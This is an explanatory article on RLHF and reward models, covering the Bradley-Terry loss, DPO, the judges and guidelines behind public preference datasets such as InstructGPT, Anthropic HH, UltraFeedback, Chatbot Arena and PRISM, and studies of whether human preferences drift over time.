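# Changing human preferences and reward models trained on past preference data

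## How recorded choices become a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes an AI model to produce output that people prefer. Developers show people two or more answers to the same question and record which one each person picks. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those picks, then adjust the original model until its answers get high scores from the reward model.

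RLHF adjusts a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. A model trained only to do this makes a poor assistant. In Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an untuned model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" continued with Bush's name, then with fragments of web-page text about Florida's governor, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A tuned model given the same words answered in two sentences and stopped.

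RLHF is now only one of several parts of tuning. Developers first train the model on worked examples of questions and answers so that it learns the format. For subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, they reward correct answers directly. Preference tuning, the part that uses RLHF, handles most of what no program can check, such as tone, length, layout, hedging and warmth. A change in people's tastes would matter most here, because the only standard for a good answer is what people chose.

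### One comparison

One prompt in Lambert's book is "How can I improve my sleep quality?" Answer A has a title, a stated goal, a numbered list for tonight, bullet points for every day, and a line about seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. Answer B is a single plain sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a quiet room. A judge, usually a paid contractor, reads both and picks A.

Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, gives the usual reason for asking judges to choose between answers instead of writing them: people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some projects collect marks, such as a score out of ten, but common practice is to train on comparisons. Judges may also rate how strongly they prefer A, on a scale of five or eight steps. Even the early work that used the eight-step scale reduced the rating to "A over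 B" before training.

Each comparison produces a record with three entries, the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Preference data is a large collection of these records. A developer may also note who judged and when, but the standard training formula uses only those three entries.

The best-documented case is still InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned in this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves labour because ordering four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ordering nine gives 36. To save money, the researchers assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each. When two contractors judged the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time.

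### From choices to a score

The next step is the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually start from a copy of the language model and replace its last layer, so that it puts out a score where it used to put out a word. They then need a rule that connects scores, which nobody observes, to choices, which the judges made. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. Then

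P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores predict a coin toss. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted rate is σ(1), or about 73%. A gap of two points predicts 88%.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied this rule to people's choices between short video clips of an agent's behaviour, with an adjustment for a constant chance that the judge simply errs. Language-model developers took over the same idea. They fit the scores by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions match the record:

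loss = −average over all records of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B, which means it predicts a 73% chance that a judge picks A. A record in which the judge chose A adds 0.31 to the training loss, and a record in which the judge chose B adds 1.31. If 73 of 100 judges pick A and 27 pick B, each pick for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27 (the probability the model gives to B), and each pick for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. Since 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73, these effects cancel and the gap stays at one point. With enough data on a pair, the score gap therefore reflects the vote share.

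Only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt matter. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction and no loss, so the zero on the scale is a convention. (Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.) A high score therefore means that an answer is better than the alternatives, not that it is good enough. As Lambert points out, the model can learn from a comparison even when both answers are wrong.

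A single score per answer also cannot always represent the preferences of a population. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three nearly equal groups and three possible answers. The first group always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, the third prefers 3 to 2, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. The population's combined preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. If the first group is very slightly smaller than the others, answer 1 gets the top score and a policy that simply maximises the score always gives answer 1, but if that group is very slightly larger, the policy always gives answer 2. The example is artificial, but it shows that a small change in who makes up the population can completely change the policy's behaviour.

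### From a score to a changed assistant

The assistant is trained as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. In each training step, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person looks at these answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage with no human labels, so the reward model's scores replaced the contractors' judgments.

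Developers do not simply push for the highest score. Writing π for the policy under training, π₀ for the model it started from, and y for an answer, they maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy makes its own answers more likely than the starting model did. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring replies.

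The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. For simplicity, assume that A and B are the only possible answers to the sleep question and that the starting model gives them equal odds. With β = 1, the tuned model gives A 73% of the time, matching the judges' vote. With β = 0.25, it gives A 98% of the time. A weak penalty therefore makes the model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time, even though 27 in 100 judges preferred the short one.

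Many developers now leave out the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, reverses the algebra above and derives the scores from the best policy. Up to a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, r(x, y) equals β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on differences between scores. Substituting the rest into the loss gives a formula that contains the policy and no separate score, so the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reinforcement learning stage. DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but it uses the same records and the same assumption about how people choose, and the policy still contains an implicit reward.

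### No variable for time

The Bradley-Terry score depends only on the prompt and the answer, and the loss weights all records equally, whatever their date. Training therefore treats choices from 2023 and 2026 as samples of the same fixed preferences. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, call this a key assumption of current methods, including DPO, and propose a version in which the score also depends on time.

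For the sleep question, suppose that 73 of 100 judges prefer the long, formatted answer in 2023, but by 2026 people have tired of bullet points and only 27 of 100 prefer it. If the two batches are pooled, each answer has 100 votes, so the fitted gap is zero and the reward model predicts an even split, which is wrong for both years. A model trained only on the 2023 batch keeps the gap at one point in favour of the long answer, which most people no longer prefer. The change also can't be seen in the pooled data, because an even split looks the same whether people disagree with one another, are individually undecided, or changed their minds between batches. Son and colleagues describe this in terms of noise, since an algorithm with no time variable treats a shift in taste as if it were careless labelling.

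The assumption that rewards stay fixed is understandable, because reinforcement learning developed around problems such as games and control systems, where the same action in the same state earns the same reward a year later. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* notes that human preferences, by contrast, drift with experience. The assumption may do little harm when a team collects a dataset in a few weeks and uses it at once, but it gets harder to defend as the records age or as a developer adds new batches to old ones.

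### What the record fixes

The policy this process produces depends on who the judges were, what instructions they had, which answers they compared, and when they compared them, none of which users of the assistant see.

A reward model can lose little accuracy when it is applied to new judges. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. But all the contractors worked on the same project under the same guidance, and the test did not measure how well the models would predict choices made years later.

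Labellers' choices depend partly on their instructions, so a labeller working from a different guide might have chosen differently on the same day. The InstructGPT researchers told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspect this is partly why the model hedged on simple questions with plain answers.

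A judge can only choose among the answers shown. Developers usually draw these from the current family of models, because Lambert and others find that training works better on such data. Munos and colleagues show that even with unlimited data, the fitted scores depend on which model wrote the answers, since each answer is implicitly scored relative to the others in the pool. When the models improve, the old comparisons are between answers that no current assistant would give.

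The contract schedule determines when preference data are collected. Lambert describes a typical purchase as weekly batches over about six weeks, which the buyer has to book well ahead. Many teams now use AI judges alongside people or in their place, but AI judgments are also tied to a date, because the language model acting as judge has its own training cut-off.

Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the newest policy, then training a new reward model and a new policy. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a growing body of work that treats reward-model training as a recurring task, but *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) still lists static reward models as a limitation of existing pipelines. A developer with new comparisons must also decide whether to discard the old ones. The standard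 loss, unless modified, weighs old and new comparisons equally.

Preference drift is change over time in the choices that the people an assistant serves would make on the same comparison. A reward signal is stale if it fitted the judgements of its collection period but no longer fits those people's judgements. A refresh means collecting new judgements and retraining on them. The practical questions are what happens to an assistant when newer judges would choose differently from the original ones, and when a refresh is worthwhile. Drift does seem to happen. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers, judged unchanged models more harshly month after month for over a year. Newer judgements are not automatically the better target, though. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) point out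 in *Moral Change or Noise?* that a person may choose differently the second time because they have thought harder about the case or merely because they are tired, and the recorded choice looks the same either way.

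## Whose judgements the datasets hold, and from when

Collecting new comparisons is slow and expensive, so many researchers train on preference data that others have published. Six datasets from 2022 and 2023 come up repeatedly in this work. They differ so much in who the judges were, what guidance they had and which answers they compared that "human preferences" means something different in each.

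Several later projects use the InstructGPT labels, which Ouyang and colleagues gathered at OpenAI, as a point of comparison. A month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described two sets of choices that Anthropic had paid crowdworkers to make, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAssistant was a volunteer effort to give people outside these companies similar data. LAION, a German non-profit, started it in 2022, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) presented the resulting dataset in *OpenAssistant Conversations*.

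All the judgements in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) came from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers the first nine months of a site where visitors vote of their own accord. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people from around the world and encouraged them to raise contested subjects.

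| Dataset | Collected | Judges | Guidance | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT labels | Before March 2022 | About 40 screened contractors | Detailed guide, revised during the project; helpfulness first | Four to nine per prompt, mostly from OpenAI's own tuned models |
| Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | Before April 2022; the last phase took about five weeks | 143 crowdworkers, mainly in the US | Little beyond "helpful and honest"; in the harmlessness set, pick the more harmful answer | Two at a time, nearly all from Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models |
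| OpenAssistant | 2022 to April 2023 | Over 13,500 volunteers | Long public guidelines | Answers that other volunteers wrote |
| UltraFeedback | 2023, before the October paper | GPT-4 | Marks from one to five on four qualities | Four at a time from 17 models, including GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2 |
| Chatbot Arena | From April 2023; the paper covers votes to January 2024 | About 90,000 visitors | None | Two at a time from over 50 models |
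| PRISM | 22 November to 22 December 2023 | 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries | None on what makes a good answer | Up to four at a time from 21 models, at most 50 words each |

Only Arena and PRISM have firm dates. For the other four, the latest possible date is the month the paper appeared, though a few details narrow it down. For example, Kilcher and colleagues had to guard against text copied from ChatGPT, so the volunteers did much of their work after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

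### The people in the pool

OpenAI chose its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement for ranking answers and for flagging sensitive text. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model partly reflects their own preferences too, since they wrote the labelling guide and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. The prompts came largely from customers admitted from a waiting list, and the first people on that list were OpenAI employees.

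Bai and colleagues kept the crowdworkers who wrote well and did not filter them on the quality of their labels. When the researchers first vetted the workforce, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Chiang and colleagues count 143 workers in total. Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with their workers' choices only about 63% of the time. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, a tuned model cited American law and polling, which Bai and colleagues attribute to training in English by workers based in the US. The same answer put American support for same-sex marriage at 60%, a figure that was bound to go out of date.

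OpenAssistant had far more people, but they were not a representative sample. Of 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89% were men, and the median age was 26. A small number of heavy contributors also supplied a large share of the material. Arena's visitors cast fewer than three votes each on average, so its votes come from a much wider base, but the visitors are still self-selected. Voting jumped whenever the site added a model or updated its rankings, which suggests an audience of enthusiasts. Kirk and colleagues describe such users as a narrow community that leans towards coding and practical tasks.

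Kirk and colleagues tried to make their judges more representative by matching samples from the UK and the US to census figures on age, sex and ethnicity. Their full sample still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. In one experiment they used participants' ratings to select a single model for everybody and varied whose ratings counted. When they counted only men's ratings, or only white participants' ratings, people outside that group tended to get a model that suited them less. No model did well with everyone, and even the best won at most 45% of the time when shown beside three others picked at random.

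Unlike the other datasets, PRISM also records how familiar its participants were with language models when they gave their judgements. In late 2023, 10% were not familiar with them at all, and only 7% reported using one every day. The same people have presumably read many more chatbot answers since then. Matching the sample to census demographics does not prevent its judgements from becoming outdated as people gain this experience.

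### What the judges had to reward

The guides differ most clearly on harmful requests. OpenAI had its labellers put helpfulness first, and the resulting model followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than an untuned model of the same size.

Anthropic did the opposite. Its workers tried to provoke bad answers and marked the more harmful of each pair, so that the other could count as the better answer in training. Bai and colleagues later regretted this design, because it trained the model to avoid harmful requests but gave it few examples of responding to them constructively, as a hostage negotiator might.

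OpenAssistant's organisers borrowed the idea of informed consent, asking volunteers to warn users about dangers instead of refusing whole categories of request, and to refuse only what was illegal or highly inappropriate. Under the ranking guidelines, judges had to penalise replies without adequate warnings. On medical, legal or chemical questions, writers had to remind users that a language model makes mistakes and that they should consult a professional. At the same time, the organisers were searching for contributions containing the phrase "as a large language model" and deleting them, because it was a sign of text copied from ChatGPT.

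All three papers appeared within thirteen months, yet their policies differ widely. Much of the difference must therefore come from the organisations rather than the period, and no single dataset represents the refusal norm of 2022. Guidance also changed within projects. Ouyang and colleagues amended their instructions as they went, and they dropped a question about whether an output was potentially harmful because it required contractors to speculate about how people would use the text.

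When a volunteer prefers the answer with the warning because the guidelines say to, the training record doesn't include that reason, so the reward model learns that people like warnings. If the organisation later changes its mind about warnings, the old records will still train the model to favour them.

Arena and PRISM avoid this problem by giving no definition of a good answer. Chiang and colleagues thought it too hard to hold Arena's many visitors to one standard, and Kirk and colleagues wanted PRISM to capture disagreement. Uninstructed votes may come closer to what users enjoy. But a developer can reread a written guide years later and see which rules no longer apply, whereas unexplained votes leave no record of the standards behind them.

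### The answers that could win

The answers in preference datasets have generally become much longer. Chiang and colleagues count an average of 79 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer in Anthropic's data, 214 in OpenAssistant and 269 in Arena. Cui and colleagues, counting separately, report 305 for UltraFeedback. PRISM is an exception, because its researchers told every model to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings or tire the participants. Anthropic's dataset contains few long answers, so a reward model trained mainly on it is largely extrapolating when it scores the long, structured replies that models give today.

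Anthropic's pairs came almost entirely from one family of models, and those models were weak by later standards. One tuned model from the project answered that five is greater than seven, and defended the answer when the researchers pressed it. Bai and colleagues improved the answers as they went. They collected the core of the data with a model that had only learned to imitate a well-behaved assistant, then showed workers the answers that an early reward model scored highest out of several (typically 16). In the last phase they used freshly tuned models, which they replaced about once a week. That phase added better answers to the helpfulness set but none to the harmlessness set.

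OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked text written by other volunteers, so its reward model was trained on rankings of human writing but then used to score text generated by a language model. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this mismatch partly explains why reinforcement learning helped their models less consistently than it had helped OpenAI's.

Later projects tried to keep any one model's habits from dominating. Cui and colleagues picked strong and weak models from the same family, so that a family's typical style would not become a marker of quality. Kirk and colleagues used 21 models expressly to keep the data from becoming outdated. This protects a dataset against the retirement of a particular model, but all 21 existed by December 2023, so participants could not vote for styles of answering that only later models introduced.

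### A judge from 2023

The judgements in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, itself a tuned model. Cui and colleagues had it score each answer separately for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written description of what each mark meant. It was shown all four answers at once and had to write reasons as well as scores. This produced marks for about 256,000 answers, which yield some 340,000 pairs, more cheaply than any team of contractors could have.

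To see whether GPT-4's ratings resembled human choices, the researchers trained a reward model on those ratings alone and tested it on four datasets labelled by people. It picked the response people preferred 67% of the time on both Anthropic's helpfulness data and summaries collected by OpenAI, 65% on answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web, and 68% on a Stanford dataset. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, which left little room for higher scores.

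GPT-4's preferences were thus fairly close to those of human judges from the years before it, because OpenAI had tuned it on human choices. Its labels indirectly reflect what an earlier group of contractors rewarded under an earlier guide. They also reflect GPT-4's own habits. GPT-4 was one of the 17 competing models, so it rated its own answers alongside the others.

Cui and colleagues argue that AI feedback improves as the models that give it improve. This is fair if someone relabels the answers with a newer judge model, but the published labels do not change. Relabelling the data with the 2023 judge would not help either, because it would apply much the same preferences as before, however much people's preferences had changed.

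A model can also pick up an older model's habits before preference tuning starts. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on worked examples from two public sets and tracked the stance the models took on contested questions. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, a small Llama model's probability of staying neutral on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a synthetic set, its neutrality barely changed and its support for immigration rose by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat had this effect because its answers came from GPT-3.5, a model known for neutral replies that verge on refusal. If so, a policy OpenAI chose for an older model carried over to another company's newer model without anyone having to decide that it should.

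### Old records in new models

For preference tuning, Bhatia and colleagues used UltraFeedback, which was by then two years old. This was reasonable because they wanted to compare three training algorithms, and a familiar, fixed dataset matters more for that than a recent one. They also built their test questions from the prompts that PRISM's participants had typed in 2023. Researchers who study changing preferences rely on these collections too, sometimes by simulating drift within them.

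Developers also combine the datasets they reuse. The best reward model in the UltraFeedback paper was trained on a mixture of GPT-4's ratings, Anthropic's helpfulness data, OpenAI's summary comparisons and the Stanford set. A developer who adopts a model like that gets judgements from several groups and several years in a model dated 2023, and cannot separate them.

It is harder to tell how much this happens inside companies. Kilcher and colleagues complained in 2023 that good feedback data often stays proprietary, and the leading developers collect their own. Public research does have newer data. Arena is still collecting votes, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* highlights Meta's Community Alignment Dataset, for which the polling firm YouGov supplied 15,000 participants in five countries. The review's other main examples are still Arena, OpenAssistant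 and PRISM. The newer datasets have added to the older ones more than they have replaced them, and the main improvement in Meta's is in whose judgements it collects.

### Records without a date or a name

Researchers studying whether preferences have changed need to know when each judgement was made and, ideally, who made it. Kirk and colleagues list the lack of judge identifiers and background information among the main gaps in earlier datasets. PRISM fills these gaps by linking every rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a profile of the rater. However, it covers a single month, so researchers can use it to compare people but not to track how their preferences change.

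OpenAssistant's messages carry a timestamp, but its published ranking of the answers merges the rankings of several volunteers by a voting rule, so it doesn't show what each volunteer preferred. Arena's votes arrive in order over years, which made the recent study of its voters' growing harshness possible. The site's own ranking method, as Chiang and colleagues describe it, corrects for how often each pair of models came up, but not for when people voted.

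Anthropic's data can be put in rough chronological order because Bai and colleagues kept the three phases of collection separate. Comparing the phases would still reveal little about whether preferences changed, because the models and the workforce both changed between phases. Bai and colleagues believe the quality of the workforce improved over time.

Judge identifiers matter as much as dates. Suppose that half the judges in 2023 are programmers, 90% of whom prefer the long, formatted answer to the sleep question, and that 56% of the other judges prefer it. Overall, 73% prefer it. By 2026 only a fifth of the judges are programmers, and the overall figure has fallen to about 63%, though nobody has changed their mind. With dates alone, this looks like a ten-point change in taste. If the mix of the assistant's users has changed in the same way, the developer should follow the new figure, because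 the people it serves would now choose differently. If only the pool of judges has changed, preferences haven't drifted, and following the new figure would make the assistant worse. Without dates or identifiers, a developer can't tell these cases apart, and one who suspects a problem can't correct for it by giving older records less weight.

### What may age slowly

None of this matters much if most of what judges reward stays the same. An answer that is correct, clear and on topic was better in 2022 and is better now, and a large part of any preference dataset probably trains reward models to favour such answers.

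PRISM offers some indirect evidence that certain preferences are stable. Before talking to any model, participants rated the importance of various qualities on a scale of 0 to 100. Being factual, fluent and helpful averaged between 86 and 89, with little spread. Sharing the participant's values averaged 54, with a spread nearly twice as wide. Qualities that people born in 75 countries agree on are unlikely to change quickly in importance. But people who agree at one time can still change their views later, and Kirk and colleagues found that these stated priorities matched only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for their choices.

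In the UltraFeedback tests, a reward model trained only on GPT-4's judgements from 2023 also predicted the choices of several unrelated groups of people, on different tasks, from earlier years. Adding human-labelled data raised its average accuracy from 67% to 71%, but only from 65.1% to 65.2% on WebGPT, the one test set whose data was left out of the training mixture. Some of what the model learned does seem to carry over to other judges, while the few points gained by adding human data look specific to each set of judges.

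Bhatia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on values. They find that the chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets take nearly the same stance on contested questions, so the data does little to shift a model's stances. Tuning on UltraFeedback with DPO moved no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change by more than 13 percentage points. A dataset that holds few opinions has few that can go out of date. The size of the shift depends on the algorithm, however. With the same data, SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the comparison with the starting model, raised support on climate change by 27 points.

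The old records also may not teach correctness well. Anthropic's workers seldom checked facts, and they often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Bai and colleagues warn that judges stop penalising a model's mistakes once the mistakes become subtle enough. An answer labelled correct is therefore one that looked correct to a crowdworker in 2022, and that standard becomes less reliable as models get better at sounding right.

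When people compared two answers in 2022, one was often plainly wrong or off the point, and judges would make the same choice today. Current models usually both give sound answers to an everyday question, so the judge has to decide on length, layout, tone or caution. The old datasets are therefore probably least reliable on the differences that still decide votes, and most reliable on those that have mostly disappeared between current assistants.

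## Evidence that judgements change

Researchers can only tell whether people's judgements change if people judge the same thing more than once. In preference datasets, a judge almost never sees the same pair of answers twice. Three studies do include repeated judgements, over periods of about a week, a few weeks and fifteen months. They give good evidence that people are inconsistent from one day to the next, and that visitors to Chatbot Arena became harder to satisfy between 2023 and 2024. There is much less evidence that people changed their minds about which of two answers is better.

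### Four reasons for a different verdict

If a developer asks people to judge the two sleep answers in 2023 and again in 2026, the verdicts may differ for several reasons. People may be inconsistent, since someone who barely prefers the long answer may pick the short one on another day. Their threshold for a good answer may have moved, so they still prefer the long answer but now find neither good enough. Their ranking may have changed, so they now prefer the short one. Or the pool of judges may have changed while each person's opinion stayed the same.

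If people's ranking of answers has changed, the reward model's scores are wrong and the developer needs newer votes. If people are inconsistent, the developer needs more votes, and the age of the votes hardly matters. If people have only moved their threshold for calling an answer good, the change has little effect on a reward model trained on comparisons, because it learns only which answer won.

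Researchers can design studies to separate these explanations. If they ask the same people both times, the pool of raters can't have changed. If they let people reject both answers, they can distinguish a change in the threshold for an acceptable answer from a change in ranking. To tell random inconsistency from a real shift, they can count the changes in each direction, because random changes should go both ways about equally often.

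*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) has a small example of this last check. Two annotators labelled contrasts, such as "rather than" phrases, in papers on language processing, and could mark them as annoying. Each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One gave the same label 61 times, switching to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like ordinary indecision. The other gave the same label 67 times, switching to "annoying" twice and never away from it. This annotator may have become less tolerant, but two random changes would go in the same direction half the time. Their rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers also rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. Their threshold may therefore have moved, but 80 repeats were too few to confirm it.

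### How often people disagree with themselves

Before treating a changed judgement as drift, researchers need to know how often people's judgements change over a few days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough figure for language-model answers. Participants compared two answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and three days later ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. The sample is very small, but the second figure led the researchers to leave slight preferences out of their tests.

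*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched PRISM for cases where the same person had scored the same content differently. One participant scored a neutral reply to the question "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The paper sorted such cases by probable cause. Some people seemed to have no real opinion, others seemed to have formed one while answering, and in some cases the rating procedure probably caused the difference. The paper attributed only one case, about 2%, to instability in a genuine preference. This sorting takes a good deal of interpretation, so the exact share shouldn't carry much weight. The paper also notes that the more widely used RLHF datasets hardly ever have the same person rate the same output twice, so nobody can measure this inconsistency in them.

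People may not hold their choices firmly either. In experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences for the opposite ones, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. If people will accept a choice they never made, one recorded choice is weak evidence of a settled preference.

Some quick changes of judgement reflect new information rather than noise, though. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated a model's answers when they first read them and again later. They often revised their ratings after acting on the answers, especially for accuracy and relevance. Someone who has followed a model's sleep advice for a week knows more about it than someone who has just read it, so their second rating is probably better, even if their taste in answers hasn't changed.

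### The same dilemmas over about a week

Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as the number of dependants, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 choices. The same six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the facts and the patients' positions so that participants would not remember the pairs.

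Of the 1,410 people who took part, Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and all five took only a little over eight days.

Response stability is the share of the time a participant gave their own more common answer to a repeated pair. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80%, or an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair. It was lowest where seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and higher where the facts were evenly balanced. People were also less consistent when they weighed more facts, and slightly less consistent when they took longer to decide.

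An instability of 20% means that two answers picked at random from the same participant will disagree about a third of the time. The measure counts how often a participant gave their rarer answer, so someone who tossed a coin at each of the six showings in three sessions would average about 34%, not 50%. On the least stable pairs, participants' instability was therefore more than half of what guessing would produce.

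Response stability can't show whether anyone changed their mind. It combines repeats from the same session with repeats from days later, so a person who wavers between A and B within half an hour gets the same score as one who switches firmly from A to B midway through the study.

The researchers therefore used a second measure, model stability. For each participant and session, they fitted a simple statistical model to that session's 60 choices and used it to predict the person's choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients. They then compared the predictions from two sessions:

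model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two sessions' models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

Noisy answers also lower this score, because a model fitted to erratic choices will differ each time. But noise should lower it by the same amount whether the sessions are two days apart or eight. Keswani and colleagues found that model stability fell as the gap grew, which suggests some real change in people's judgements. The correlation was only −0.12, though, so the length of the gap explains very little of the variation.

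The researchers split participants at the median on both measures. The largest groups were the 153 people who were unstable on both and the 147 who were stable on both. People in the stable group came to rely more on whichever fact mattered most to them, which either tiredness or clearer thinking could explain. People in the unstable group kept using many facts and changed the weight they gave them from session to session.

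Keswani and colleagues then tested how well AI models could predict these choices. They trained a small neural network for each participant on 80% of that person's choices, using the Bradley-Terry rule, and tested it on the rest. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on half of everyone's choices pooled together. The gap shrank to 5 points, but the pooled model made more errors on every group than the personal models.

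Random inconsistency would be enough to cause these gaps, but it would not make predictions worse over time. To test whether predictions did get worse, the researchers trained a network on one session and checked its errors on successive batches of ten questions from later sessions. For the unstable group, errors rose with distance from the training data when the network was trained on the first, third or fourth session. When it was trained on the second, the rise narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06). The rises were smaller for everyone else. So for over a third of the participants, a model of their own choices became less accurate within days. Boredom may account for part of this, because people who answer more carelessly in later sessions also become harder to predict.

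The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and the results cover less than a third of those who started. Kidney allocation is an unfamiliar problem, and few people have a settled view on it. Opinions about the layout of a chatbot's answer might be firmer, or they might be more casual because less depends on them.

### One research idea, rated twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, studied experts judging their own subject over a longer gap. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University, 21 of them faculty members, to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI system. The seventh was the same in both rounds and came from someone else's published paper close to the participant's field. All the ideas were in the same format, and participants were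 not told that one would return.

Participants gave the repeated idea an overall score from 0 to 10, and the average score rose by 0.44 points in the second round. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the result is compatible with no change. The P value was 0.121, so a shift at least this large would occur about 12% of the time if there were no real change. When Zhang and colleagues reran the test with different rules for removing outliers, the average shift stayed between 0.31 and 0.48 points, but P ranged from 0.036 to 0.226. Whether the shift is significant therefore depends on which participants the analyst excludes, and this test doesn't adequately support the word "drifts" in the title.

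The better-supported finding is that individual ratings are noisy. The researchers measured agreement between scores in the two rounds with a statistic that equals 1 when everyone repeats their score exactly and is near 0 when the first score doesn't help predict the second. The result was 0.586. They calculate that a person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale before anyone could be confident that their view had changed.

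Participants also rated each idea on eight qualities, including originality, clarity and ease of implementation, and the researchers estimated how much each quality counted towards the overall score. None of these weights changed significantly between rounds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people's priorities stayed stable while their leniency shifted. However, the study had 63 participants and the change in one weight was close to significant (P = 0.071 after adjustment), so it may have missed a change in priorities.

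Zhang and colleagues ran a further check with 24 other participants, who rated the same seven ideas in both rounds. Average scores rose by 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. The researchers take this as a sign that familiarity with the survey doesn't push scores up. It also counts against drift, because if scientists' standards were changing generally, these scores should have changed too.

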